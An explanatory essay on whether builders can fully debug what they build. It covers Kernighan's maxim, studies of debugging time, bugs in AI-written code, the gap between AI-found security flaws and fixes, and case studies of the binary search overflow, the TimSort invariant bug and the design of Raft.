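# Can designers fully debug the systems they build, and how much understanding must they have to spare?

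## Kernighan's argument and what debugging involves

Debugging means finding out why a system misbehaves and removing the cause. Whether a system's builders can ever finish debugging it is an old question in computing. It comes up for a ten-line search routine, for operating-system kernels with mathematical proofs of correctness, and for AI models, whose behaviour comes from numbers set by an automatic training process rather than from rules a person wrote.

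The best-known form of the question is a remark in *The Elements of Programming Style*, a book by Brian Kernighan, a computer scientist then at Bell Labs, and P. J. Plauger. Kernighan and Plauger took programs from textbooks, showed what was wrong with them and drew maxims from the results. In chapter 2 of the second edition (1978), they write that everyone knows "debugging is twice as hard as writing a program in the first place". If you use all your cleverness to write a program, they ask, "how will you ever debug it?"

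In a blunter version that circulates online, whoever writes code as cleverly as possible is "by definition, not smart enough to debug it". The source of this wording is uncertain. In his December 2012 essay *Kernighan's lever*, the programmer Linus Åkesson quotes both versions and doubts that the second is Kernighan's, because "by definition" is an odd thing to write there. The phrase is odd because the conclusion doesn't follow from the meaning of "debug". It depends on a claim about how hard debugging is compared with writing code, and that claim could be false.

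### One small program

Most of the vocabulary fits into a single example. A weather station records the temperature every hour, and somebody writes a program to report the day's highest reading:

```
highest(readings):
    best = 0
    for each r in readings:
        if r > best:
            best = r
    return best
```

A **specification** states what a system should do, so that people can judge its behaviour. Here it might be to return the largest of the day's 24 readings. The program does this all summer, but on a January day when every reading is below zero, it returns 0, a temperature the station never recorded. This error is a **bug**, a difference between what a system does and what its specification requires or its designer intended.

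**Debugging** means finding the cause of a bug and removing it. Someone who complains about the January page has only noticed the bug. To debug the program, somebody has to trace the 0 to the line `best = 0` and start `best` at the first reading instead. Jon Bentley's collection of programmers' maxims includes one from Tom Duff of Bell Labs, which says roughly that the first step is to make the program fail repeatably. With the weather program that takes a moment, since anyone can feed it the January list again. When a fault depends on timing, or on what someone else's machine was doing at the time, people sometimes never get past this step.

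**Testing** means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. A tester who chose only days in July would have passed the faulty version. Nor could anyone try every day. If readings run from −50.0 to 50.0 degrees in steps of a tenth, each hour has 1,001 possible values and a day of 24 hours has about 10^72 possible lists. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had this gap in mind when he remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. (Strictly, a program with few enough inputs is an exception, because a tester can try them all. Few useful programs are so small.)

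**Verification** closes the gap differently, by showing, usually with a proof, that a system meets its specification in every case covered. The proof for the repaired program takes one line. After each reading, `best` holds the largest reading so far, so after the last reading it holds the largest of the day.

Now suppose the sensor writes 999 whenever it breaks down. On such a day the repaired program reports a high of 999 degrees. The program still meets its specification and the proof is still sound, but nobody wanted that number. Checking that a specification describes what people want is called **validation**. Reading the code isn't enough to do it here, because the code doesn't show that the sensor writes 999 when it breaks down.

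"Fully debugged" is ambiguous. It may mean only that nobody has seen the program fail, which was true of the faulty version from April to October. It may mean that the program cannot fail under its specification, which is true of the version with the one-line proof. Or it may mean that the specification is also right, which has not yet been shown for any version of the weather program. Kernighan's remark concerns a more modest task, removing a failure that has already appeared. A designer who cannot do that has little hope of achieving the stronger guarantees.

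### The argument in numbers

Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this.

1. Every program has a difficulty *d*, the least ability that a person needs to write it.
2. Debugging that program takes an ability of 2*d*.
3. The designer has an ability *A*, no greater on the day of debugging than on the day of writing, and works alone.
4. The designer wrote the hardest program they could, so *d* = *A*.

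The designer then needs 2*A* to debug the program but has only *A*. If *A* is 100, a program of difficulty 100 takes 200 to debug, and one of difficulty 70 takes 140, which is still too much. The designer can debug only programs of difficulty 50 or less. In general, the condition is 2*d* ≤ *A*, so a prudent designer keeps a program's difficulty *d* to at most *A*/2.

The unused half of the designer's ability is **conceptual margin**, the understanding beyond the minimum needed to make a system work, which is left over for finding and fixing its faults. How much margin a designer needs depends on how much harder debugging is than writing. If debugging takes *k* times the ability that writing takes, a designer with ability *A* can fully debug only systems that take at most *A*/*k* to write. Our designer, with an ability of 100, could build at 91 if *k* were 1.1, but only at 25 if it were 4.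 If *k* is 1 or less, the designer needs no margin. Kernighan's factor of 2 is a figure of speech, but the amount of margin needed depends heavily on it.

Kernighan's argument also depends on what "hard" means. If "twice as hard" means that debugging takes twice as long, the designer only needs to allow more time. The argument works only if debugging requires a level of ability that the designer may lack, however much time they have. Some debugging surely does, but much of it seems more like a long search that mainly takes time.

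The conclusion depends on three further assumptions, each weaker than its symbolic form suggests. One is that ability is a single quantity, so that the same *A* applies to both writing and debugging. But even a brilliant programmer won't find the cause of the 999 fault without knowing what the sensor does when it breaks, whereas the technician who installed the sensor might find it at once.

The argument also relies on a fixed ratio, *k*. But the same task can be done by a program that is easy to debug or one that is miserable to debug, and the programmer has some control over which one gets written. Simplicity lowers *k*. So does what one might call a **theory one level above** the code, meaning an account of why the design works in more general terms than the code itself. For example, "`best` holds the largest reading so far" is a tiny theory of this kind. If *k* depends on how people build,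 then the advice to attempt less is only half of what follows from the argument, and possibly the less useful half.

The last assumption is that the designer works alone and without tools. Real designers have colleagues, and tools that pause a running program or record what it did. These help a good deal, though the experiments below show a drawback.

### Two replies

Åkesson disputes the premise that a programmer's ability is fixed. He points out that writing intricate code is a learned skill, and that people build skill by working slightly beyond their present level. Most people avoid that effort unless something pushes them into it. A program that should work but doesn't is a very good push, because pride, stubbornness and curiosity add to the pressure of the deadline. In his view, programmers who write the cleverest code they can may not yet be smart enough to debug it, but they become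 more able by struggling with it. He calls this mechanism Kernighan's lever. Programmers who always write below their level to avoid the struggle also miss the improvement.

Åkesson's lever is a persuasive account of how programmers get better, but whether it answers Kernighan's argument depends on the numbers. A designer with *A* = 100 who wrote a program of difficulty 55 needs an ability of 110 to debug it, and might well gain the extra 10 in a hard week. One who wrote at difficulty 100 needs to double their ability, which is much more than "slightly beyond". The lever therefore helps people who overshoot the safe limit by a little, or everybody if the true ratio is close to 1. The program also stays broken for the people who depend on it while its author learns. Åkesson does grant that there are sometimes compelling reasons to take the dull option.

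A physicist who blogs as 4gravitons argues in *Understanding Is Translation* that to understand something is to translate it into terms a person can handle more easily. Some people want an algorithm they can run on odd cases, some want a physical picture with energy and momentum, and some want definitions and axioms. A good translation can explain any detail without containing every detail at once. This view challenges the assumption that makes Kernighan's argument seem inevitable, which is that understanding a thing means holding a model of it in the head with every detail clear. On that assumption, if the code already fills the head, there is no room left to model it going wrong. The physicist notes that people use the same reasoning to argue that a mind cannot analyse itself, since it would need a larger mind to hold the model.

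The January bug supports this. A programmer could trace the faulty code through all 24 comparisons, or could check whether `best` holds the largest reading so far after just the first reading, −3. At that point `best` should be −3 but is 0. This check finds the fault in one step and takes less ability than a full trace.

The physicist concedes that a translation need not be faithful, but thinks it can still represent everything one cares about. A reader of the post, Philip Cannata, asked how anyone knows that. He compared it to a familiar mistake in statistics, where an analyst narrows many predictors down to a few and then estimates the error using only those few. His worry is a good one, because every translation leaves things out, and a bug can be in what was left out. The sentence about `best`, for example, doesn't help with the 999, since it treats whatever the sensor writes as a reading.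 Translation does invalidate the inference from "I used all my cleverness" to "I cannot debug this", but only for faults that show up in the translated version, and somebody had to have enough understanding to spare to make the translation.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured *k*, but researchers have estimated the share of time developers spend debugging, and their estimates vary widely. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024, who reported spending about 9% of their working week on debugging, 11% on coding and 12% on meetings and other communication. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, watched 30 hours of video in which 11 professionals streamed their work on open-source projects. Debugging took 48% of a session on average, ranging from 13% to 95%. They also cite an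 estimate of 14% from logs of debugger use, and developers' own estimates of 20% to 60%.

The figures conflict less than they seem to. A log of debugger use misses everyone who debugs by printing values to the screen, and the streamers used log output 70% of the time when they inspected a program's state. The Microsoft percentages are shares of the whole working week, including meetings. Debugging took 9% of the week and coding 11%, so debugging was 45% of the time spent on the two, close to what Alaboudi and LaToza saw. Neither sample is strong (about 8% of the invited Microsoft developers answered, and people who program in front of an audience may be unusual), but the rough agreement is encouraging. Debugging seems to take about as much time as writing code. This is some evidence against "twice as hard" if hardness is effort, but it doesn't bear on the claim if hardness is a threshold.

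The variation in debugging time matters more than the average. Alaboudi and LaToza counted 89 debugging episodes, each running from the first sign of trouble until the developer fixed the defect or stopped trying, and 25 of them took up 80% of the total time. Marc Donner of IBM similarly joked in Bentley's collection that 0.8% of his bugs were hard and the rest were syntax errors, trivial slips and pointer errors.

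In 79 of the 89 episodes, the developers were chasing defects they had just introduced, which is the case Kernighan describes. These episodes took six minutes on average, and 86% ended in a fix. The other ten began with a bug report and took 51 minutes on average. Half of them ended without a fix, because the developer either could not get enough information to reproduce the fault or postponed the work. Programmers, then, can mostly debug code they have just written. When the developers gave up, they cited priorities or missing information and never a lack of ability, though few people would admit to that in front of a live audience.

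Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues ran a more controlled trial in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017). They gave 12 people, 11 of them professional software engineers, 27 real bugs from find and grep, Unix tools of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. Each bug came with a short report, the source code and a failing test. The participants had to identify the faulty statements, explain how the error arose and write a patch. They reported spending an average of 32 minutes on each diagnosis and 16 on each patch.

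One of the bugs was in find, which lets a user ask for files younger than a given number of days by putting a minus sign before the number. The faulty version returned files of exactly that age instead. The function that read the minus sign also moved a pointer past it, so a second call to the function missed the sign and the program searched for an exact age. One participant's patch put the pointer back only in the "younger than" case. The supplied test then passed, but requests for files *older* than a given age still failed.

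That was typical. Paid professionals wrote 290 patches, and 282 of them, or 97%, passed the test that came with the bug, which meant only that the test showed no failure. The researchers' stricter review passed 182, or 63%. Of the 108 bad patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the fault, 19 suppressed the symptom and 7 applied a wrong workaround.

The trial also counts against any fixed ratio between writing and debugging, because a fix that is quick to write can take much longer to find. Four bugs were very difficult to diagnose, and three of those needed a change to only one line. One was a crash caused by memory corruption far from where the program failed.

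The evidence on thresholds is mixed but suggestive. In a pilot, five graduate students who rated themselves advanced or expert in the language produced a total of five patches in a day. In the main trial, a professional worked through 27 bugs in 21.5 hours, roughly ten times the students' rate per person. The difference looks more like the students reaching a limit than working slowly, though five students in a supervised laboratory are a small sample.

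On average, ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug, and those who disagreed were less confident. Only one bug was very difficult both to diagnose and to patch, and only one participant patched it correctly. A team that includes that person can fix the bug, so for this argument a group's *A* is nearer to its best member's than to its average. But the group must also recognise which patch is correct, and the tests supplied with the bugs were little help in this trial because nearly every patch passed them.

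None of these twelve people had written find or grep. They were strangers to the code, and the trial is about strangers.

### When an AI wrote the code

More and more programmers are unfamiliar with code in their own projects. In Kernighan's argument, the author's ability, *A*, is at least equal to the program's difficulty, *d*, because the author wrote the program. When an AI model writes it instead, *d* can be well above the programmer's *A*. The programmer may then be unable to debug the program even if debugging is no harder than writing.

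The results of Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey fit the worry. 66% of respondents complained of AI answers that were almost right, and 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code took more time, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages may well be out of date.

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, inspected 914 changes to public projects whose descriptions seemed to attribute a fault to an AI tool, read 299 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI. All 20 said that the tools save time and effort, but 19 said that they produce subtle bugs which are hard to spot by reading, in code that looks valid. Sixteen had at some point abandoned a piece of AI-written code because they could not make it work, which is very like the limit Kernighan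 described. The interview sample is small and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, and the changes they studied stop at October 2025.

The interviewees most often described the problem to the model and asked it to try again until the result was satisfactory. This can succeed without anyone learning the cause, but it can also produce one failed fix after another. In one conversation, the model called a function that did not exist. When the developer reported the error, the model offered several more faulty fixes and eventually returned to a version with the original fault. Many of the interviewees also have a second model review the code, which is closer to having a colleague review it.

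Incomplete specifications also cause faults. Where Tufano and colleagues could identify a fault's cause, the most common was that the user had not fully stated the requirements (43 cases). The most common cause on the model's side was losing track of a long conversation (28 cases).

Åkesson's lever may not work if programmers hand the difficult work to an AI model. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examined competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI help, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer rapid retries while debugging. Programmers who showed these signs more strongly gained skill more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Yao interprets this to mean that elite programmers use AI alongside practice, while others use it in place of practice. However, the study inferred AI use from the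 records, and its link to slower skill growth is a correlation.

Experiments suggest something similar but don't settle the question. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. Shen and Tamkin found that professional engineers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and finished little or no faster. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, mostly among people who had asked it to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. Participants in both studies chose how to use the tool, so the difference in results could reflect differences between the people. If the pattern holds up, Åkesson's reply still holds for people who use AI to understand a fault but is weaker for people who leave the fault to the AI.

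### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

AI has also changed the first stage of debugging, noticing that something is wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which gives outside partners access to its strongest models to look for vulnerabilities, or bugs that an attacker can exploit. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running list of the results.

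Poireault (2026) described the state of the ledger that November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a report for Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to maintainers of open-source projects. The count came from Patrick Garrity. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared the 217 fixes with a total of 37,966 findings, or under 0.6%, and called this "a staggering failure".

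That fraction is too harsh. The larger number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw Claude produced, before anybody had checked it. The smaller number is too low because it leaves out some repaired flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's reading with the company's own page and found that 217 covers only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair. Its figures for 2 November 2026 follow.

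| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Examined by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

On this count, about 12% of the reported flaws have a patch, which is well above 0.6% but still leaves repair far behind discovery. The gap was also widening. Between 8 September and 2 November, by VulnCheck's tally, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates to its total and marked 15 more flaws as fixed. Some of the gap is due to delay, since patches take time and many of the reports were recent.

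The first bottleneck is independent human review, which Anthropic describes as the rate-limiting step. The outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. They confirmed 94.2% of those, including bugs that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything, so the maintainers must check those reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, of 34 published reports, the project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and accepted six as real but of low severity, while nine still awaited a verdict.

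KIberblick runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, which has reported 120 flaws across 15 projects, 80% of them now fixed. It attributes the fix rate to checking every finding and attaching a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it, which applies Duff's maxim to other people's software. The site is praising its own work, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has an interest in a rival source looking poor. None of these counts shows whether a flaw remains unfixed because the maintainer does not understand it or because they have not had time. At curl, the volume of reports alone was enough to change the rules. Since 26 October, the project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche".

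## Binary search: a proof above the code and the bug it missed

A serious bug in binary search went unnoticed for two decades, even though the whole routine takes only a minute to read. Because the code is so short, the oversight suggests a lack of understanding rather than a lack of time.

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the target. It repeats this on what is left. Searching a list of a billion items takes at most 30 looks.

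```
search(list, target):
    low = 0
    high = length of list - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if list[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else if list[mid] > target:
            high = mid - 1
        else:
            return mid
    return "not found"
```

Positions are numbered from 0, and the division drops any remainder. Suppose the list is 3, 8, 12, 19, 27, 31, 44 and the target is 27. The routine looks at position 3 and finds 19, which is too small, so `low` becomes 4. It looks at position 5 and finds 31, which is too large, so `high` becomes 4. It then looks at position 4 and finds 27.

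Programmers have found binary search surprisingly hard to get right. Bloch (2006) recalls in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley asked new doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon to write one, then dissected one of their attempts in front of the class. Most of the attempts were broken. Bentley also noted that the first binary search was published in 1946, but the first that worked for lists of every length did not appear until 1962.

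### The invariant

Bentley taught his students to ask what stays true while the loop runs. Such a condition is called an **invariant**, and it explains why the result is right. In the weather program, the invariant was that `best` holds the largest reading so far. In binary search, it is that if the target is in the list, its position lies between `low` and `high`, inclusive. The proof that the routine works takes four steps.

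1. At the start, `low` is the first position and `high` is the last, so the invariant is true of any list.
2. Suppose the invariant is true and the item at `mid` is smaller than the target. Because the list is sorted, every item before `mid` is too small as well. The target can only be at `mid + 1` or later, so moving `low` there keeps the invariant true. The same reasoning works in reverse when the item is too large.
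3. Since `mid` lies between `low` and `high`, each pass either finds the target or removes at least one position from the range. The loop must therefore end.
4. If the routine returns `mid`, it has just seen the target there. If the loop runs out, no positions remain between `low` and `high`, so by the invariant the target is not in the list.

This argument is a theory one level above the code, so it applies equally well to a version in another language or to a person searching a drawer of index cards. It also explains details that might seem unnecessary, such as the `+ 1`. If a programmer writes `low = mid` instead, the invariant stays true but step 3 fails. When two positions are left, `mid` equals `low`, so the range may never shrink, and the program would then hang. A programmer who knows the proof and sees the search hang can go straight to the lines that are supposed to shrink the range.

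In a mid-1980s *Programming pearls* column, Bentley wrote that automatic program verifiers were still mostly talk. He thought the research had produced something more valuable, a "fundamental understanding of computer programming". He used that understanding to prove his own binary search correct, and then tested it.

### Where the proof met the machine

Bloch later wrote the binary search in Java's standard library. In 2006 he announced that it had a bug, which had been there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The version Bentley had proved correct contained the same bug, in the line that computes the midpoint, `mid = (low + high) / 2`.

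Java stores these numbers in 32 bits, and the largest it can hold is 2,147,483,647. If a sum exceeds that, Java in effect subtracts 2^32, which makes the result negative. Suppose a search of a very long list has reached `low` = 1,200,000,000 and `high` = 1,500,000,000.

```
true sum        2,700,000,000
minus 2^32      4,294,967,296
stored sum     -1,594,967,296
mid              -797,483,648
```

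The midpoint should be 1,350,000,000, but the code computes −797,483,648. No list has that position, so Java stops with an error. In C, the program may keep running with unpredictable results.

The bug appears only in lists of more than 2^30 items, about 1.07 billion, and only for some targets. In a list of 1.6 billion items, the routine finds anything in the first half, but a search that moves into the second half fails on its next pass, when `low` is 800,000,000 and `high` is 1,599,999,999. Bloch points out that lists of this size were inconceivable when Bentley was writing but common at Google by 2006. A tester in the 1980s could have run the midpoint line separately with two large numbers, but only someone who already suspected the addition would have thought of it.

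The proof is sound for mathematical integers. Step 3 needs `mid` to lie between `low` and `high`, and the average of two integers, rounded down, always lies between them. But Java's `+` matches ordinary addition only up to a limit, and the proof didn't show that the sum of `low` and `high` would stay under it. In the first exercise of his chapter, reproduced in a programmer's study notes (c’est la vie's *Programming Pearls*), Bentley describes the proof as "still unfinished by some standards" and asks how to show that the program is free of errors such as word overflow. For twenty years, hardly anyone had a reason to go back and check.

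Writing `mid = low + (high - low) / 2` fixes the bug. With the numbers above, that is 1,200,000,000 plus 150,000,000, and no intermediate result exceeds `high`. The fix Bloch offered for C was also wrong, because C leaves the result undefined when a sum of two signed integers overflows. Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed this out, and Bloch added a note thanking him in 2008.

Bloch concludes that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. That's reasonable, but Bentley did test, and his tests missed the bug. Another remedy is to prove the program correct for the machine's own arithmetic. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, describe three ways that KeY, a tool for building and checking proofs about Java programs, can treat integers. It can use ideal integers, which they reject for real code. It can treat any sum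 that overflows as an unknown number, so that a proof succeeds only if overflow cannot happen or does not matter. Or it can model the wrapping exactly, which they found tedious. Under either of the last two settings, an attempt to prove Bloch's original routine correct for lists of any length would have failed at the midpoint line. A proof for the machine's arithmetic still depends on the compiler and the hardware working correctly, which matters more for whole systems such as the seL4 kernel.

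### TimSort and the array that was never big enough

The binary search code followed the theory, but the machine's arithmetic did not. The bug in TimSort, a much more elaborate routine, was in the code itself, which did not follow the theory. Tim Peters designed TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of computers, phones and cloud services use it.

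TimSort divides a list into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges them. It keeps a record of the lengths of the runs still waiting to be merged. Under the invariant Peters intended, each length in the record is greater than the next one and greater than the next two combined. The lengths then grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the newest run back to the oldest, so even an enormous list leaves only a few dozen runs waiting. Java's programmers relied on this when they gave the record 40 places for long lists.

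Each time TimSort adds a run, a procedure called `mergeCollapse` merges runs until the invariant is true again. The original version checked only the newest three entries. de Gouw and colleagues give an example in which the record, just after the 30 has arrived, reads

120, 80, 25, 20, 30.

Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, and also less than 30, the procedure merges the 25 with the 20, which leaves

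120, 80, 45, 30.

The procedure now stops, because 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and 45 is greater than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant has failed one place beyond where the procedure checks. With the right input, this happens often enough for the record to need more places than Java allowed. The program then crashes in a different procedure, the one that adds new runs, and someone who looked only at the crash would see an array that was too small.

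In a bug report, OpenJDK's *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, a Java user had already identified the broken invariant and the missing check, and proposed adding the check. The user also mentioned enlarging the array, but warned that it would not be easy to prove how much space was enough. The maintainers raised one of the array's sizes from 19 to 24 and left the invariant broken.

de Gouw and colleagues then set out to verify the supposedly repaired code, in work they first published in 2015. The proof would not go through. KeY left them with a statement it could not prove, about the fourth entry from the end of the record. This told them where the invariant broke and suggested checking one more entry. They also constructed lists to provoke the crash.

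| Length of list | Places needed | Places Java provided |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 19, later 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

They suggested either restoring the invariant, which they preferred, or enlarging the array to 49 places. Python restored the invariant, even though its array was so large that no existing computer had enough memory to trigger the crash. The fix in Peterson (2015), *cpython (2.7): fix merge_collapse to actually maintain the invariant it purports to*, added two lines and removed one.

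Java's maintainers chose 49. One of them, David Holmes, asked on their mailing list how anyone knew that this was "big enough". Priima (2015), in *8072909*, replied that the number was in the paper and that the sort had passed a test on a list of 2,147,483,644 items. Two weeks later, Peters (2015) remarked that it is hard to work out how much is enough without the intended invariant.

An array of 49 places was still too small. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) produced a list that needs 50. They traced the mistake to a hand-written proof in the 2015 paper, which wrongly claimed that the invariant could not fail at two neighbouring entries. They calculated that the unrepaired algorithm never needs more than 86 places for any list that Java can hold, but their proof is long and, by their own description, more technical than insightful. That summer,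 Java's developers added the missing check instead of enlarging the array again. The check is in the code that Sandoz reviewed in June (*RFR*, 2018), and OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort* records the fix in versions 11.0.1 and 12.

The same team got one proof right and another wrong. The correct proof was checked with KeY and was about the repaired algorithm, which has a simple invariant. The wrong one was a pen-and-paper argument about an algorithm for which they admit they could not state a correct invariant. It's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the checker and how much to the invariant, but both are reasons to repair the theory before calculating anything from it.

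For the successful proof, verifying most of the procedures took about three person-months, and the two hardest had to wait for improvements to KeY. The team wrote more than 500 lines of specification. They gave up their original goal of proving that TimSort's output is sorted, and showed only that the routine finishes without crashing.

### What the theory gives a debugger

An invariant is a prediction about every step of a run, so a debugger can look for the first step where it fails. In TimSort, that step may come long before the crash and in a different procedure. Checking the whole record after each call to `mergeCollapse` would have stopped the program at 120, 80, 45, 30, right after the faulty procedure ran. In binary search, printing `low`, `mid` and `high` on each pass would have exposed the bug, because `mid` was −797,483,648, which is not between `low` and `high`.

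The theory also helps people judge a repair. A larger array and an extra check both make the failing test pass, but the larger array leaves the invariant false. Anyone who knew the invariant could tell this without running the code.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explanations at three levels: what the system computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how a physical device carries the algorithm out. For binary search, the task is to find an item in a sorted list, the algorithm is repeated halving, and the physical level includes the 32-bit numbers. The invariant connects the first two levels by explaining why halving accomplishes the task.

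Marr's levels help classify faults. The overflow comes from the machine and would not occur on a computer with unlimited integers. TimSort's missing check is a fault in the algorithm and would break the invariant on any computer. Java's maintainers responded by allocating more memory, which is a change at the wrong level. Marr regarded the levels as only loosely connected. That may well be a sensible way to divide the work of understanding a brain, but it is risky for debugging, because the midpoint bug was in the connection between the algorithm and the machine.

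Marr's explanations can be written down, but the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the theory behind a program could not be. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, with the code and documents secondary. In the sense Naur takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who has a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say how each part relates to the world outside, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. By that standard, the theory of binary search includes knowing how long people's lists are, so somebody had to notice when that changed.

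Naur's evidence comes from two industry cases. In one, a group extending another group's compiler had the full code, long design notes and personal advice. Even so, several of its major proposals were patches that would have ruined the design. The compiler's original developers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. In the other case, the programmers who diagnosed faults in a 200,000-line monitoring system had worked on it full-time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at individual installations had the documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced programmers solved easily. These are anecdotes, some second-hand, but they fit the trouble Java's maintainers had with TimSort.

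Naur's further claim that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone seems too strong in light of TimSort. De Gouw and colleagues were outsiders who began with the code, its comments and a text file describing the algorithm, and they arrived at an invariant that the repaired code maintains. This took them months, much of it spent revising the specification each time a proof failed. Writing the theory down also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. The invariant had been in the comments on Java's `mergeCollapse` all along, yet the maintainers changed the size of the array twice before they changed the procedure.

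## Raft and Paxos: choosing an algorithm people can understand

Peters designed TimSort for speed, and other people later spent years working out what kept it correct. By contrast, when Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout, computer scientists at Stanford, designed an algorithm called Raft, they chose between alternatives by asking which would be easier to explain. If faults are easier to find in a design chosen this way, a designer can gain conceptual margin without attempting a smaller task.

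### Keeping five copies the same

Raft solves **consensus**, the problem of getting several computers to agree even if some of them fail. Suppose a company keeps its files on five servers, so that the files survive if two servers break. Each server has a numbered list of commands, called its log, and carries them out in order. If the logs match, so do the files. Servers may crash and restart, and the network may delay or lose messages, but no two servers may ever carry out different commands at the same position in the log.

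The usual solution relies on majorities. Any two majorities of five servers share at least one server, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. If a majority has stored a decision, anyone who later contacts a majority will reach at least one server that stored it.

Paxos, which Leslie Lamport published in 1998, applies this idea to one position in the log at a time.

1. A server that wants to act as coordinator picks a number higher than any it has seen and sends it to the others.
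2. Each server that has not seen a higher number promises to ignore lower ones. It also reports the last command it accepted for this position, if any, and the number attached to that command.
3. Once a majority has promised, the coordinator must propose the reported command with the highest number. If nobody reported a command, it may propose any.
4. When a majority accepts the proposal, the decision is final.

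Suppose servers A, B and C accept "delete file 7" under number 1, and then A crashes. E tries to take over with number 2 and gets promises from C, D and itself. C reports the deletion, so E must propose it again, even if E had a different command waiting. If only A and B had accepted the deletion, E might have received no report of it and proposed "rename file 7". A's proposal could then no longer get a majority, because C, D and E would have promised to ignore number 1.

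A log needs one of these decisions for every position, and Paxos typically lets the servers decide position 8 while position 7 is still undecided. A new coordinator must then find and fill the gaps. Ongaro and Ousterhout write in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2014) that they needed almost a year to understand the complete protocol, and that they got there partly by designing an alternative.

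Raft treats the log as a whole. It divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. A server that has not heard from a leader for a while asks the others for votes. Each server votes at most once per term and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A candidate with a majority of votes therefore already has every entry that is final. From then on, entries travel only from the leader to the other servers, and a server adds an entry only if the one before it matches the leader's.

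Raft's restrictions on logs remove many of the cases a person has to keep in mind. If gaps are possible, the first ten positions of a server's log can be filled in 2^10, or 1,024, patterns. Without gaps there are only 11, one for each length from 0 to 10. A leader also never collects old entries from its followers or overwrites its own, so nobody has to consider what would happen if it did.

The designers also dropped a mechanism they could not get right. At first they ranked the servers to choose between competing candidates in an election. The ranking caused subtle problems when a high-ranked server failed, and each time they adjusted the rules, new corner cases appeared. They replaced it with a random delay. Each server waits, for example, between 150 and 300 milliseconds before it stands for election, so one server usually wins before the others start. In their tests, elections without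 randomness took more than ten seconds because the vote kept splitting, but with 5 milliseconds of randomness the median time without a leader was 287 milliseconds.

In Raft, an entry from an earlier term can be overwritten even after a majority of servers hold it. Suppose there are five servers, and server 1 leads term 2, copies an entry to server 2 and crashes. Server 5 wins term 3 with the votes of servers 3 and 4, writes a different entry at the same position in its own log, and crashes too. Server 1 comes back, wins another election and copies its old entry to server 3, so three of the five servers now hold it. If server 1 crashes again, server 5 can still win an election, because its last entry has a later term, and it will then overwrite the entry that the majority holds. A Raft leader therefore treats an entry from an earlier term as final only once a majority also holds a later entry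 from the leader's own term.

### The classroom experiment

To find out whether Raft was easier to understand than Paxos, Ongaro and Ousterhout tested 43 students in advanced courses at Stanford and Berkeley. Each student watched a video lecture on one algorithm and took a quiz, then did the same for the other. About half began with Paxos. The quizzes covered the basics and asked students to reason about corner cases.

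The 43 students scored a mean of 25.7 out of 60 on Raft and 20.8 on Paxos, and 33 of them did better on Raft. Of the 41 who answered each survey question afterwards, 33 thought Raft would be easier to implement and 33 thought it would be easier to explain.

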